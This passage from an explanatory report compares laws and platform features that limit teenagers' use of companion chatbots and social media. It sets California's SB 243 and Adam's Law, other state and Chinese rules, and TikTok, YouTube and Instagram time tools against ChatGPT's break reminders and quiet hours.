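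The three-hour rule applies to "continuing" interactions, but the enacted text (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) does not define the term. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, noted that a pause of a few minutes might or might not restart the count. If it does, a teen who chats from 4:00 to 6:50 and returns at 7:00 need not see a reminder until 10:00. The law also requires the reminder only "by default" and does not specify who may turn it off.

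It is also unclear when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. OpenAI knows this if a teen entered a real birthdate, but an automated age estimate or a remark in a chat may not count as knowledge. Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for SB 243 partly because it thought companies could easily ignore this standard, according to California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final vote. The group also objected to late amendments that cut back notices to users. An earlier draft had required notices every three hours for all users.

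Anyone injured by a company's violation of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, 40 of them would cost a company $40,000. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that a glitch affecting one notice could expose a company to a lawsuit. The injury requirement removes much of that risk, since a person would have a weak case if the missed notice didn't harm them.

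### Whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT

SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of its intended purpose. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and discuss personal matters such as a breakup.

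The law excludes some smart speakers, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify for the last exclusion, since nearly half of US teens have used chatbots for fun.

The legislative record is mixed on whether the law covers general assistants like ChatGPT. The analysis contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. It also recorded TechNet's objection that the definition still included general-purpose models. TechNet wanted a narrower law, so it had a reason to stress how broad this one was, but legislators passed it without an exemption for general assistants.

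OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers ChatGPT a companion chatbot. Its support for a second California law, SB 1119, which uses the same definition, suggests that it expects the definition to cover ChatGPT. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote for the company that policymakers had tried to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature", which would have been unnecessary if the law did not cover ChatGPT.

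### California's daily limit from July 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will require companion chatbots to limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), makes these limits default settings that only a parent can change. If a teen has no linked parent account, nobody can change them. ChatGPT's quiet hours, by contrast, take effect only after a parent sets them up.

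The daily limit covers all of a company's companion chatbots together, so a teen can't get more time by switching between them. The session limit is easier to get around, because the law doesn't say how long a teen must stay away before a new session begins.

The new law also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder. It instead requires companies to provide "usage reminders" and to remind users "periodically" during long chats that they are talking to AI, but it sets no interval for either. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks. Because the deletion has no start date of its own and most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, California appears to have no break-reminder requirement for the first half of 2027. OpenAI could still keep its own reminders during that period.

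Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, without SB 243's $1,000 minimum.

ChatGPT has no daily limit now, so OpenAI would need to add one to comply. *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI's letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, lists quiet hours, study hours and break reminders as "healthy-use features" the company already offers. OpenAI praised the bill for giving parents tools to "guide and limit" use, but did not mention the one-hour and two-hour defaults in the letter.

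OpenAI gives up little by supporting these limits if its own figures are right, because a teen who averages less than 15 minutes a day will rarely reach two hours. The limits would matter more to Character.ai, whose average user spends about two hours a day on it, according to a statistics website cited in the SB 243 analysis.

OpenAI also helped to shape the proposal. The company and Common Sense Media had planned a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but dropped it after other advocates criticised the approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes SB 1119 as an attempt to build on that measure.

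### New York and other states

New York requires a different message, for adults as well as minors. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator of an "AI companion" must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. It doesn't have to suggest a break. Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

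OpenAI has a better argument for exempting ChatGPT in New York than in California. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that New York excludes systems used "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California excludes those used "only" for such purposes. OpenAI's figure on how many teens use ChatGPT for learning and productivity would support its argument in New York.

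MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders to minors that they are talking to AI, while the other nine, including California and New York, use a three-hour interval.

Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter interval for reminders but doesn't require them to suggest a break. It does restrict chatbots from discouraging minors from taking one. Oregon's law takes effect the same day and requires the same combined message as California's every three hours. It applies when a company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so an age estimate like OpenAI's is more likely to trigger it.

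There is no equivalent federal rule. The Future of Privacy Forum listed three proposals in Congress in 2026: the SAFE Bots Act, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act. At the end of August, O'Leary still described "the absence of federal action".

### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules on emotional AI services on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, a day before OpenAI announced more frequent reminders for teens. According to Jiang (2026), they apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide "continuous emotional interaction". This is narrower than California's test, since the Chinese rules may not cover a chatbot that could meet social needs but mostly answers questions. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the rules are relevant here only as a comparison.

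According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft version required services to prompt users of any age to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use. The final rules may use a different figure. The draft also required an easy way to leave and barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to end a session. A similar requirement elsewhere might have led OpenAI to add a clearly labelled exit button to ChatGPT's pop-up.

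### Six hours of chatting under each rule

Suppose a 15-year-old starts their first chatbot conversation of the day at 4 p.m. and continues it without a pause until 10 p.m. The table shows the latest time each rule would allow for its required message, assuming the rule covers the chatbot and the company knows the user's age.

| Rule | First message | Later messages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
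| New York | 4:00 | 7:00 and 10:00 | Not a human |
| Washington, from January 2027 | 4:00 | Every hour from 5:00 | Not a human |
| ChatGPT's reported trigger | 5:30 | Unknown | A break, and sometimes that it is AI |
| China's draft | Just after 6:00 | Not specified | A break |
| California's SB 243, and Oregon from January 2027 | 7:00 | 10:00 | A break, and not a human |

SB 243 also requires companies to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, but doesn't specify when. Adam's Law would prevent the six-hour chat unless a parent had raised the limits. The session would end at 5:00, and if the teen immediately started another, the daily limit would end it at 6:00.

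ChatGPT reportedly reminds teens to take a break an hour and a half before California's SB 243 requires it, so the law gives OpenAI no reason to remind them sooner. The law also affects few teens, since by OpenAI's count under 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight.

The law could still matter for teens who move between chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw no reminders during three-hour sessions spread across several conversations. If a court treated such a session as one continuing interaction, a teen who kept going past three hours without a reminder would have evidence of a violation. The institute's tests don't show a violation, because its sessions ended at about the point when the law first requires a reminder.

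OpenAI's 2025 sample break reminder would not have met SB 243's requirements on its own because it didn't mention AI, though some reminders now do. A reminder due at three hours has to suggest a break and say that the chatbot is AI, or OpenAI has to show the two messages separately.

### The dispute over "this is not a human" notices

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that repeatedly telling people a chatbot is not human may do little good and could hurt some of them. Laestadius said it would be a mistake to assume that the notices greatly reduce risk for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

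The possible harm depends on the conversation. A lonely teen who has just described a bad day at school may feel worse if told that nobody is there, while a teen revising chemistry will probably ignore the same reminder. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo also pointed to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Presumably, the fear is that emphasizing the separation between user and chatbot could strengthen such a wish.

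This is an opinion paper, and the case doesn't show that a notice caused or worsened anything. MSUToday (2026) reported that the researchers urged colleagues to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

Supporters think the interruption is useful even when the information is not new. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York Assembly member Alex Bores argued in 2025 that people who know they are talking to AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. Bores spoke before the paper came out, so he was not responding to it directly. His argument covers users who already know they are talking to AI, but not those who feel worse after the interruption.

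Both sides could be right about different users. A notice might slow the attachment of a teen who has been chatting for a week but distress one who has relied on a chatbot for a year. If the researchers are right about the second teen, Washington's hourly rule is the riskiest in the table, because it produces seven notices in six hours, compared with three under New York's rule. A plain suggestion to take a break avoids most of the problem because it doesn't tell the teen that the chatbot isn't human.

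### Whether anyone has measured the effect

No regulator appears to have measured whether a required reminder changes what minors do. In January 2026, industry groups opposing a bill to tighten SB 243 told California legislators that nobody had yet had a chance to see how the law worked in practice, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). They were right about the timing, since the law had taken effect less than two weeks earlier.

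From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicidal users. They don't have to report how many minors saw a break reminder or stopped after one, so the required reports won't show whether reminders lead minors to take breaks.

Adam's Law may slowly produce more evidence. By January 2028, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, though this doesn't measure whether the features reduce chatbot use. Independent audits, due from 2029 for chatbots already available, must document any tests of whether a company's safeguards work. The full audit reports will be confidential, and only a high-level summary will be published. A June 2026 version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but legislators dropped that provision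 before the final vote.

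## Default time limits on TikTok and YouTube

Regulators have not measured the effects of their reminder rules, but TikTok tested its own time limit on teenagers. The results became public in 2024 through a state lawsuit. They include the change in teens' total daily use, a figure OpenAI has not given for ChatGPT's break reminders.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

Every TikTok user under 18 starts with a daily limit of 60 minutes, without any setup by the teen or a parent. Keenan (2023), the company's head of trust and safety, announced the limit in *New features for teens and families on TikTok*. When teens reach the limit, TikTok interrupts the videos, and they can close the app or enter a passcode to keep watching.

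The teen knows the passcode, so this is a soft limit. Typing the code takes slightly more effort than tapping "Keep chatting" on ChatGPT's pop-up, and Keenan presented that effort as the purpose of the design, because it makes teens take "an active decision" to continue. Teens can also switch the limit off, according to TikTok's 2023 help page *Screen time*. If they do and then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, TikTok prompts them to set their own limit.

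Keenan wrote that an earlier prompt of this kind had increased the use of TikTok's time tools by 234% in tests. He gave no starting level, so use could have risen from 1% of users to about 3%, or from 20% to 67%. He also acknowledged that researchers do not agree on how much screen time is too much. TikTok chose 60 minutes after consulting the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital.

### When a parent holds the passcode

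Parents can turn the soft limit into a hard cap through Family Pairing, TikTok's parental controls. They set the minutes for each day of the week, and a teen who reaches the limit needs a passcode from the parent to continue. Common Sense Media describes this as a one-time code for that day, so the teen can't reuse it the next day.

TikTok's announcements and outside guides differ on the shortest time limit parents can set. *New ways we're supporting parents and helping teens build balanced digital habits* (Presser, 2025) gives 30 minutes on weekdays as an example, while Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, says the minimum is 40 minutes. TikTok also gives parents a dashboard showing how long their teen spent on the app, how often the teen opened it, and how the time was split between day and night. OpenAI's help page describes no equivalent dashboard for parents using ChatGPT's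 controls.

In March 2025 TikTok added Time Away, its counterpart to quiet hours. Parents can use it to block the app at times they choose, once or on a repeating schedule. A teen can ask for extra time, but the parent decides.

In the same update, TikTok introduced a night-time prompt for users under 16. If they were using the app after 10 p.m., a full-screen message with calming music interrupted the feed. Those who carried on got a second full-screen message that was harder to dismiss. Presser reported that the "vast majority" of teens in pilot countries kept the prompt on. Teens could keep it on and still ignore it, so this result doesn't show whether the prompt got them to stop using the app.

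By November 2025 TikTok had turned on a 10 p.m. meditation feature by default for teens. It also began awarding badges to users who stay off the app at night or keep to a daily limit (TikTok, 2025). The company said early tests were encouraging because more people returned to its new well-being page than to the old screen-time menu. It gave no figure for total time spent on TikTok.

### What TikTok's own test found

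Kentucky and other states sued TikTok in October 2024, drawing on internal company documents. According to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok tested time-limit prompts and found that teens' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of about 1.4%.

Both figures are averages per teen per day. It is unclear how long the experiment ran, how many teens took part, or whether the prompts they saw matched the passcode screen that TikTok launched in 2023. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with most teens obeying the limit. If every teen had stopped at 60 minutes, the average could not have been higher than 60.

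Kentucky argued that TikTok never meant the tool to reduce use. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the company judged the tool by three measures, which did not include time spent. The first was whether media coverage increased public trust in TikTok. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent" (Boise State Public Radio, 2024). The complaint also alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teens' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day.

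Kentucky interprets that last allegation to mean that TikTok would have weakened a limit that worked. The project manager's sentence makes this interpretation more likely, though a company might have innocent reasons to review any change that affected use so much. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok did not return to the issue after finding such a small effect.

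TikTok replied that the complaint quoted its documents selectively and out of context. This objection is fair for the project manager's remark, because one employee's message may not reflect company policy, but it is weaker for the two averages. More context could change what the averages mean, for example if the test had lasted only a few days, but TikTok is the party that could supply it.

### What a small average can hide

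An average drop of 90 seconds could come from very different changes among individual teens. It would result if one teen in 20 cut their use by half an hour and nobody else changed. It would also result if half of teens cut ten minutes and the other half added seven, perhaps because some of them took the 60-minute limit as a normal amount to watch.

Teens who never reach 60 minutes also lower the average drop, because they don't see the prompt. If only half the teens in the test reached the limit, the average drop among those who did would be three minutes.

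The heaviest users matter most here. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reported that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. If everyone in a group that size had cut 21 minutes, they would account for the whole drop cited in Kentucky's complaint and still be watching for around four hours.

Given the average, at most one teen in 40 can have cut their use by an hour or more a day, provided that nobody's use went up. A tool could be well worth having for those few teens, but TikTok would need to publish results by level of use to show that they exist.

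In February 2026, the European Commission said in preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that TikTok's time tools were easy to dismiss and added little friction. It also said that parental controls might not work because they demand time and skill from parents. Euronews (2026) applied the first criticism to the one-hour default for teens. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", and they don't decide the outcome of the investigation. TikTok's own experiment supports the Commission on the narrower point that the default doesn't reduce use much.

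### The two-hour cap in Alabama

On 25 September 2026, TikTok settled a lawsuit in which Alabama accused it of harming young people with an addictive product. Under the settlement, TikTok will have to replace its soft limit with a stricter one for teens in the state. The terms include a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and a "productive pause" after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use (CBS News, *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*). Parents can lower the two-hour limit (Everett, 2026, *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*) or agree to more time (Loupia, 2026, *TikTok va limiter le temps d’écran des ados après un accord*).

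The Alabama cap is twice as long as TikTok's default limit, but a teen can't extend it alone. The average teen in Kentucky's complaint, at 107 minutes a day, would not reach the cap. A teen who watches for four and a half hours would lose two and a half hours. If 7% of teens watched that much and all kept to the cap, the average for all teens would fall by 10.5 minutes, seven times the drop in TikTok's experiment. That is very close to a 10% drop, the level at which TikTok allegedly planned to reconsider its design. Some of these teens would get a parent's permission or use another account, so the real drop would be smaller.

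Other states may get similar terms. TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, had already urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt daily limits that teens can't turn off in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

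### YouTube's reminders

YouTube has no default limit on teens' total viewing. It relies on two reminders, both on by default for users aged 13 to 17.

YouTube's break reminder appears after every 60 minutes of viewing unless the teen or a supervising parent picks another interval. It fills the screen on both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical clips, according to Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube*. The video stays paused until the teen dismisses the message or presses play. The teen can also change the interval or turn the reminder off from the message itself, according to YouTube's *Take a break reminder*.

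YouTube's timer resets if the user closes the app, signs out, changes device or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. A teenager who watches for 55 minutes, then closes and reopens the app, can watch for almost another hour before a reminder appears.

The timer also doesn't count some viewing on televisions. The reminder is part of the mobile app, and its timer doesn't run while a phone is casting video to another screen or playing downloaded videos. More people now watch YouTube on televisions than on phones, according to YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026), so this gap could be large, though teens may differ from viewers as a whole.

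The bedtime reminder appears at a set time of day or when the video playing at that time ends, and the teen can dismiss it or ask for another in 15 minutes. YouTube's *Set a bedtime reminder* confirms that teens can turn this one off too.

### The limit on Shorts

Parents have a stronger tool for Shorts, a limit on the time a teen spends scrolling the feed. YouTube announced it on 14 January 2026, according to Android Authority's *YouTube is getting a new way to limit exposure to Shorts* (2026), and said parents would soon be able to set it to zero. YouTube's help page gives March as the start of the zero option. The longest setting is two hours a day, according to Kanchwala's *YouTube Improves Parental Controls* (2026).

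When a teen reaches a limit set by a parent, YouTube stops them scrolling the Shorts feed until the next morning. If the teen set the limit, the message they see includes an option to ignore it, according to YouTube's *Set a Shorts feed limit*. On TikTok, too, whether a teen can ignore the limit depends on who controls it.

The Shorts limit doesn't apply to the rest of YouTube, so a teen who reaches it can move on to long videos. It is still a sensible way to restrict the part of the service that parents worry about most. YouTube gave the example of a parent who sets the limit to zero while a teen uses the site for homework, then raises it to 60 minutes during a long car trip.

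It also has the same weak point as ChatGPT's quiet hours. Parent and teen must both agree to link their accounts, and either can end the supervision at any time, according to YouTube's *Supervised teen account*. YouTube does not appear to have published how many parents set a Shorts limit, how many teens keep the reminders on, or how often anyone stops watching after seeing one, so it is unclear whether its reminders work better or worse than TikTok's prompts.

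### What each tool counts

The services differ in what they measure before they interrupt a teen, as well as in how firmly they do it.

| Tool | What triggers it | On by default for teens | How a teen can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily limit | 60 minutes in a day | Yes | Enter their own passcode |
| TikTok's limit under Family Pairing | Minutes in a day, chosen by a parent | No | Get a passcode from the parent |
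| TikTok's Time Away | The clock | No | Ask the parent for extra time |
| YouTube's break reminder | 60 minutes in one sitting | Yes | Dismiss it |
| YouTube's parent-set Shorts limit | Minutes of Shorts in a day | No | Watch other videos |
| ChatGPT's break reminder | Reportedly 90 minutes within three hours | Yes | Dismiss it |
| ChatGPT's quiet hours | The clock | No | Wait until the block ends |

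A daily count includes heavy use that comes in short bursts. A teen who uses TikTok for 25 minutes of every waking hour reaches the 60-minute limit in the third hour. The same pattern on ChatGPT would never reach the reported trigger for a reminder, and quiet hours do not depend on minutes of use.

A limit on total daily minutes can also interrupt use that worries nobody. A student who spends ten minutes with ChatGPT on each of six school subjects would use up an hour without one long session. YouTube partly avoids this problem by limiting only Shorts, which has its own feed. ChatGPT handles homework and idle conversation in the same chat window, so OpenAI would have to classify each conversation to do something similar. A teen could get around that by adding a homework question to a casual chat.

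OpenAI will have to count teens' daily use in California anyway once Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027. The law's two-hour default resembles TikTok's Family Pairing limit more than TikTok's ordinary limit, because a teen can't extend the default alone. For the one-hour session limit, OpenAI could copy YouTube's timer, but a teen could then start a new hour by closing and reopening the app.

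## Instagram's reminders, sleep mode and parental supervision

Instagram, like TikTok, has a daily limit that a teen can't get past alone, but only if a parent sets it. Every teen also gets weaker tools for managing time, which work without a parent's involvement. In August 2026 Instagram's owner, Meta, agreed to introduce a two-hour daily limit that will apply to teens automatically.

### The tools from 2021 to 2026

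Instagram introduced its first break reminder, Take a Break, in 2021. Users had to turn it on and could ignore it. In March 2022 Meta added parental supervision, which links a parent's account to a teen's once both agree. The parent can see how long the teen spends on the app and set a daily limit, and the teen can ask for extra time, according to Meta's guide for families.

Instagram added night-time nudges in early 2024. Teens who spent more than ten minutes on short videos or private messages after 10 p.m. saw a suggestion to close the app. They couldn't turn the nudges off, but MediaPost's *Instagram's 'Nighttime Nudges' Feature Aims to Help Teens Curb App Use* pointed out that they could keep using Instagram for as long as they liked.

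In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, a set of restrictions that Instagram applies automatically to users under 18 (Meta, 2024). Teens get a notification to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day, and sleep mode mutes notifications and sends automatic replies to messages from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to Instagram, teens also see a reminder to close the app during those hours.

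Teens under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings, while 16- and 17-year-olds can change some of them alone, according to Invezz's *Instagram launches 'teen account' with enhanced parental supervision options* (2024). A 14-year-old therefore can't turn off the 60-minute reminder without a parent's permission, but can dismiss it each time it appears and keep scrolling.

| Tool | Introduced | On by default for teens | Who can loosen it | Whether a teen can carry on |
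|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 2021 | No | The teen | Yes |
| Daily limit under supervision | 2022 | No | The parent | Only if the parent grants more time |
| Night-time nudges | 2024 | Yes | Teens can't turn them off | Yes |
| 60-minute reminder | 2024 | Yes | A parent for under-16s; older teens themselves | Yes |
| Sleep mode | 2024 | Yes | A parent for under-16s; older teens themselves | Yes |
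| Two-hour daily limit | Due by late February 2027 | Yes | The parent | Only in messages, settings and long videos |

Teens can also set their own daily limit. The settings screen on Meta's page for parents offers five lengths, from 15 minutes to two hours, or "Off".

### What sleep mode can change

Sleep mode covers the same nine hours as a typical overnight block on ChatGPT, but teens can still use Instagram during that time. Muting notifications can only help teens who would otherwise have returned to the app because of one, such as a teen who might have been woken at 11 p.m. by a new comment. Teens who are already scrolling get only a reminder to close the app.

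Meta had reason to expect muting to reduce use. A May 2020 internal presentation included a diagram with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the presentation, which became public through a New Mexico lawsuit. The diagram isn't an experiment and doesn't show the size of the effect, but Meta made it for its own staff and had little reason to exaggerate the tool's effect.

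The same judgment cites an August 2022 Meta presentation, "Late Night Use", from before sleep mode existed. Meta estimated that 7.4% of teens who used Instagram in a given week did so at hours likely to cut into sleep. New Mexico had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, so a similar share there would be around 14,000 teens. Meta also estimated that 18.3% of teens who used Instagram in a given week showed some behaviour associated with problematic use.

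Meta has since said that teens in Teen Accounts spend less time on Instagram at night, but it gave no number. It could settle the question by repeating its 2022 count. Muting notifications would probably have less effect on ChatGPT use, because teens usually open a chatbot to ask it something, not because a friend has posted.

### How many teens have a supervising parent

Meta does not appear to have published the share of teens under parental supervision. In May 2026 it said that the number of US teens enrolled had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no starting figure (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms*).

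Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snapchat's parent company, Snap, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

Snapchat's figure suggests that the rough estimate that 14% of families use ChatGPT's quiet hours is too high. If linking accounts is as rare on ChatGPT as on Snapchat, the true share is at most 2%. However, Snapchat's figure is nearly three years old, and parents may take more interest in a chatbot than in a messaging app.

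Usage is much higher for tools that are on by default. Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have stayed in Teen Accounts' default restrictions. That figure includes teens who never opened the settings menu as well as those who chose to keep the restrictions, so it doesn't show how many teens want them or how many parents have reviewed them.

The permission rule for under-16s further raises the share who remain in the default restrictions, because a parent must be supervising the account to approve a change. If, for example, one in ten of these teens had a supervising parent, at least 90% would remain in the default restrictions even if every supervising parent agreed to loosen them. That minimum rises as the share of teens with a supervising parent falls.

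A better test of what teens accept would be the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who keep the 60-minute reminder, because they can turn it off on their own. Meta has not given that number. The 97% figure covers all the restrictions together, including private accounts and content filters, not the time tools separately. It also leaves out teens who signed up as adults. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* reports that the company has a system for finding these teens and has used it to move millions of accounts into the teen settings.

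The two kinds of figure also measure different things. A parent who links an account and sets a 45-minute limit has taken several steps and will probably enforce the limit, while a teen who keeps the 60-minute reminder can still ignore it, just as teens can ignore TikTok's night-time prompt.

When Meta announced alerts for supervising parents in February 2026, Josh Golin of Fairplay told Fortune (2026) that all children deserve protection, "regardless of whether their parents have enrolled". He added that a product shouldn't be marketed to teens if they can't use it safely without a parent's intervention. His first point is a strong argument for default protections. The second depends on how much harm unsupervised use does, which uptake figures don't measure.

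### An outside test of Instagram's safety tools

In 2025, Arturo Béjar, who once ran the Meta engineering team responsible for user protection, helped test Instagram's safety tools for teens. He worked with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several nonprofits founded by bereaved parents. The testers created accounts and sent messages and comments between them to see what each tool did.

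Testers found 53 Instagram tools and tested 47. They left out two because testing them would have required uploading harmful content, and four because they judged them to have more to do with privacy or choosing content than with safety. Thirty of the 47 (about 64%) no longer existed, didn't work, or were very easy to bypass, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*.

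Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said it misstated how the tools work and how millions of families use them, TribLive reported. Reuters confirmed part of the findings in its own tests. Its reporters used small variations on banned search terms to find content that Instagram was supposed to hide from teens, according to Daily Sabah.

The 64% figure isn't a failure rate for Instagram's time tools, because it also covers tools for messages, search and content. It is also awkward to judge a reminder by how easily teens can bypass it, since Meta deliberately lets them dismiss it. The 60-minute notification could appear on time every day without changing a teen's use of Instagram. Testers can use invented accounts to check whether the notification appears, but they need data on real teens to learn how they respond to it.

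The day after the report came out, Meta announced that it had placed hundreds of millions of teens in Teen Accounts and was expanding them on Facebook and Messenger, Time reported. The number of teens enrolled is not evidence against the testers' finding that many of the tools failed.

### Project MYST

The research most directly relevant to parental limits is Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social-emotional Trends), an internal Meta study that the lawyer Mark Lanier presented at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. His client, a young woman identified as Kaley, or KGM, had accused Meta and other companies of designing addictive products that damaged her mental health.

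Meta ran the study with the University of Chicago and surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Huanqiu's *Meta内部研究披露:家长监督对遏制青少年社交媒体沉迷效果有限* reported that parental and household factors had almost no association with how attentive teens said they were to their own social media use. This held whether parents or teens reported how closely the parents supervised. The American Bazaar reported that teens who had been through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their use.

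Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* went further than this and presented the result as proof that controls don't work. But a 45-minute daily limit might reduce a teen's time on Instagram even if he remains just as absent-minded about his use.

The survey also can't separate the effect of a limit from the reason a parent set it. A mother might set one because her son spends three hours a night on Instagram. If he drops to two hours, the limit has worked, but he still uses the app more than a neighbour's child who never needed a limit. Across many families, this pattern could hide a real benefit.

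The study also provides little evidence about Instagram's own supervision tool. It covered parental oversight in general, including household rules and limits set on the phone. Its sample of 1,000 was large enough to detect a fairly weak link across all families, but if supervision were as rare on Instagram as on Snapchat in 2024, only about 20 of the teens would have had it.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he was not familiar with the details of the study, although a document showed that he had approved it. In a March 2025 deposition about a different survey, he called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). That criticism would apply equally to MYST and to surveys with results more favourable to parental controls.

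Reason's *Parents, Not Lax Regulation, To Blame for Tweens' Excessive Screen Time* describes a study in which adolescents whose parents monitored and limited their screen use had less screen time and less problematic social media use. The Institute for Family Studies found that children who had more self-control, or whose parents restricted and supervised their screen time, were far less likely to spend four hours a day on social media.

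These results have a similar weakness, though it may run in the opposite direction. Parents find it easier to limit a child who is already willing to put the phone down, so a limit could look effective without changing anything. The studies also measured hours and problematic use, while MYST's best-documented result concerns attentiveness, so they contradict MYST less directly than they seem to. Together, the studies and MYST leave open whether limits work for families that choose them, but MYST gives reason to doubt that stricter parents generally produce teens with better control over their use.

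### What the trials revealed about the time tools

Meta faced several trials in 2026 over harm to young people. The trials revealed far more about heavy use than about the tools meant to reduce it. The 67-page New Mexico judgment cites several internal Meta documents but gives no figure for how many teens use Instagram's daily limits, how many dismiss the 60-minute reminder, or how much time either saves.

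Among New Mexico teens, the top 1% by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. A reminder at 60 minutes would reach these teens with nearly four hours of use still to go.

The judge ordered Meta to keep its Teen Account features in New Mexico for five years and added a limit for under-18s of 90 hours a month on Instagram and Facebook combined. Meta must also show new teen users a daily information screen for their first 30 days, on topics that include nudges and self-imposed limits. This could raise uptake of the optional tools by making more teens aware of them.

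School districts suing Meta in a separate case offered another explanation for low uptake. They alleged that Meta had built many of its youth safety tools in ways that made people unlikely to use them, according to TechSpot. The allegation would be easier to judge if Meta published how many teens have each tool switched on.

Meta lost the New Mexico jury trial and the Los Angeles case in March, Gizmodo reported. A third trial, in a case brought by a large group of states, opened in Oakland in August. Mosseri had begun to testify when the two sides settled, PBS reported, so the states never finished presenting their evidence.

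### The two-hour limit Meta agreed to

Under the settlement, Meta must limit teens to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. The settlement covers most US states but not New Mexico. Both restrictions will be on by default, and only a parent can loosen them. TikTok accepted nearly the same terms in Alabama a month later.

The two-hour limit has several exceptions, according to court documents described by PPC Land (2026). Private messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. A teen who has used up the two hours on short videos can still watch a long one or message friends until midnight, and can keep messaging after that. Meta may not suggest these alternatives when the time runs out.

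Meta also has to add up a teen's use across accounts, including unlinked accounts that share a device, phone number or email address. ChatGPT's quiet hours, by contrast, apply only to the linked account. When a parent approves a change, Meta must ask whether it should last for a day, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back, so a parent who loosens a limit temporarily doesn't have to remember to restore it.

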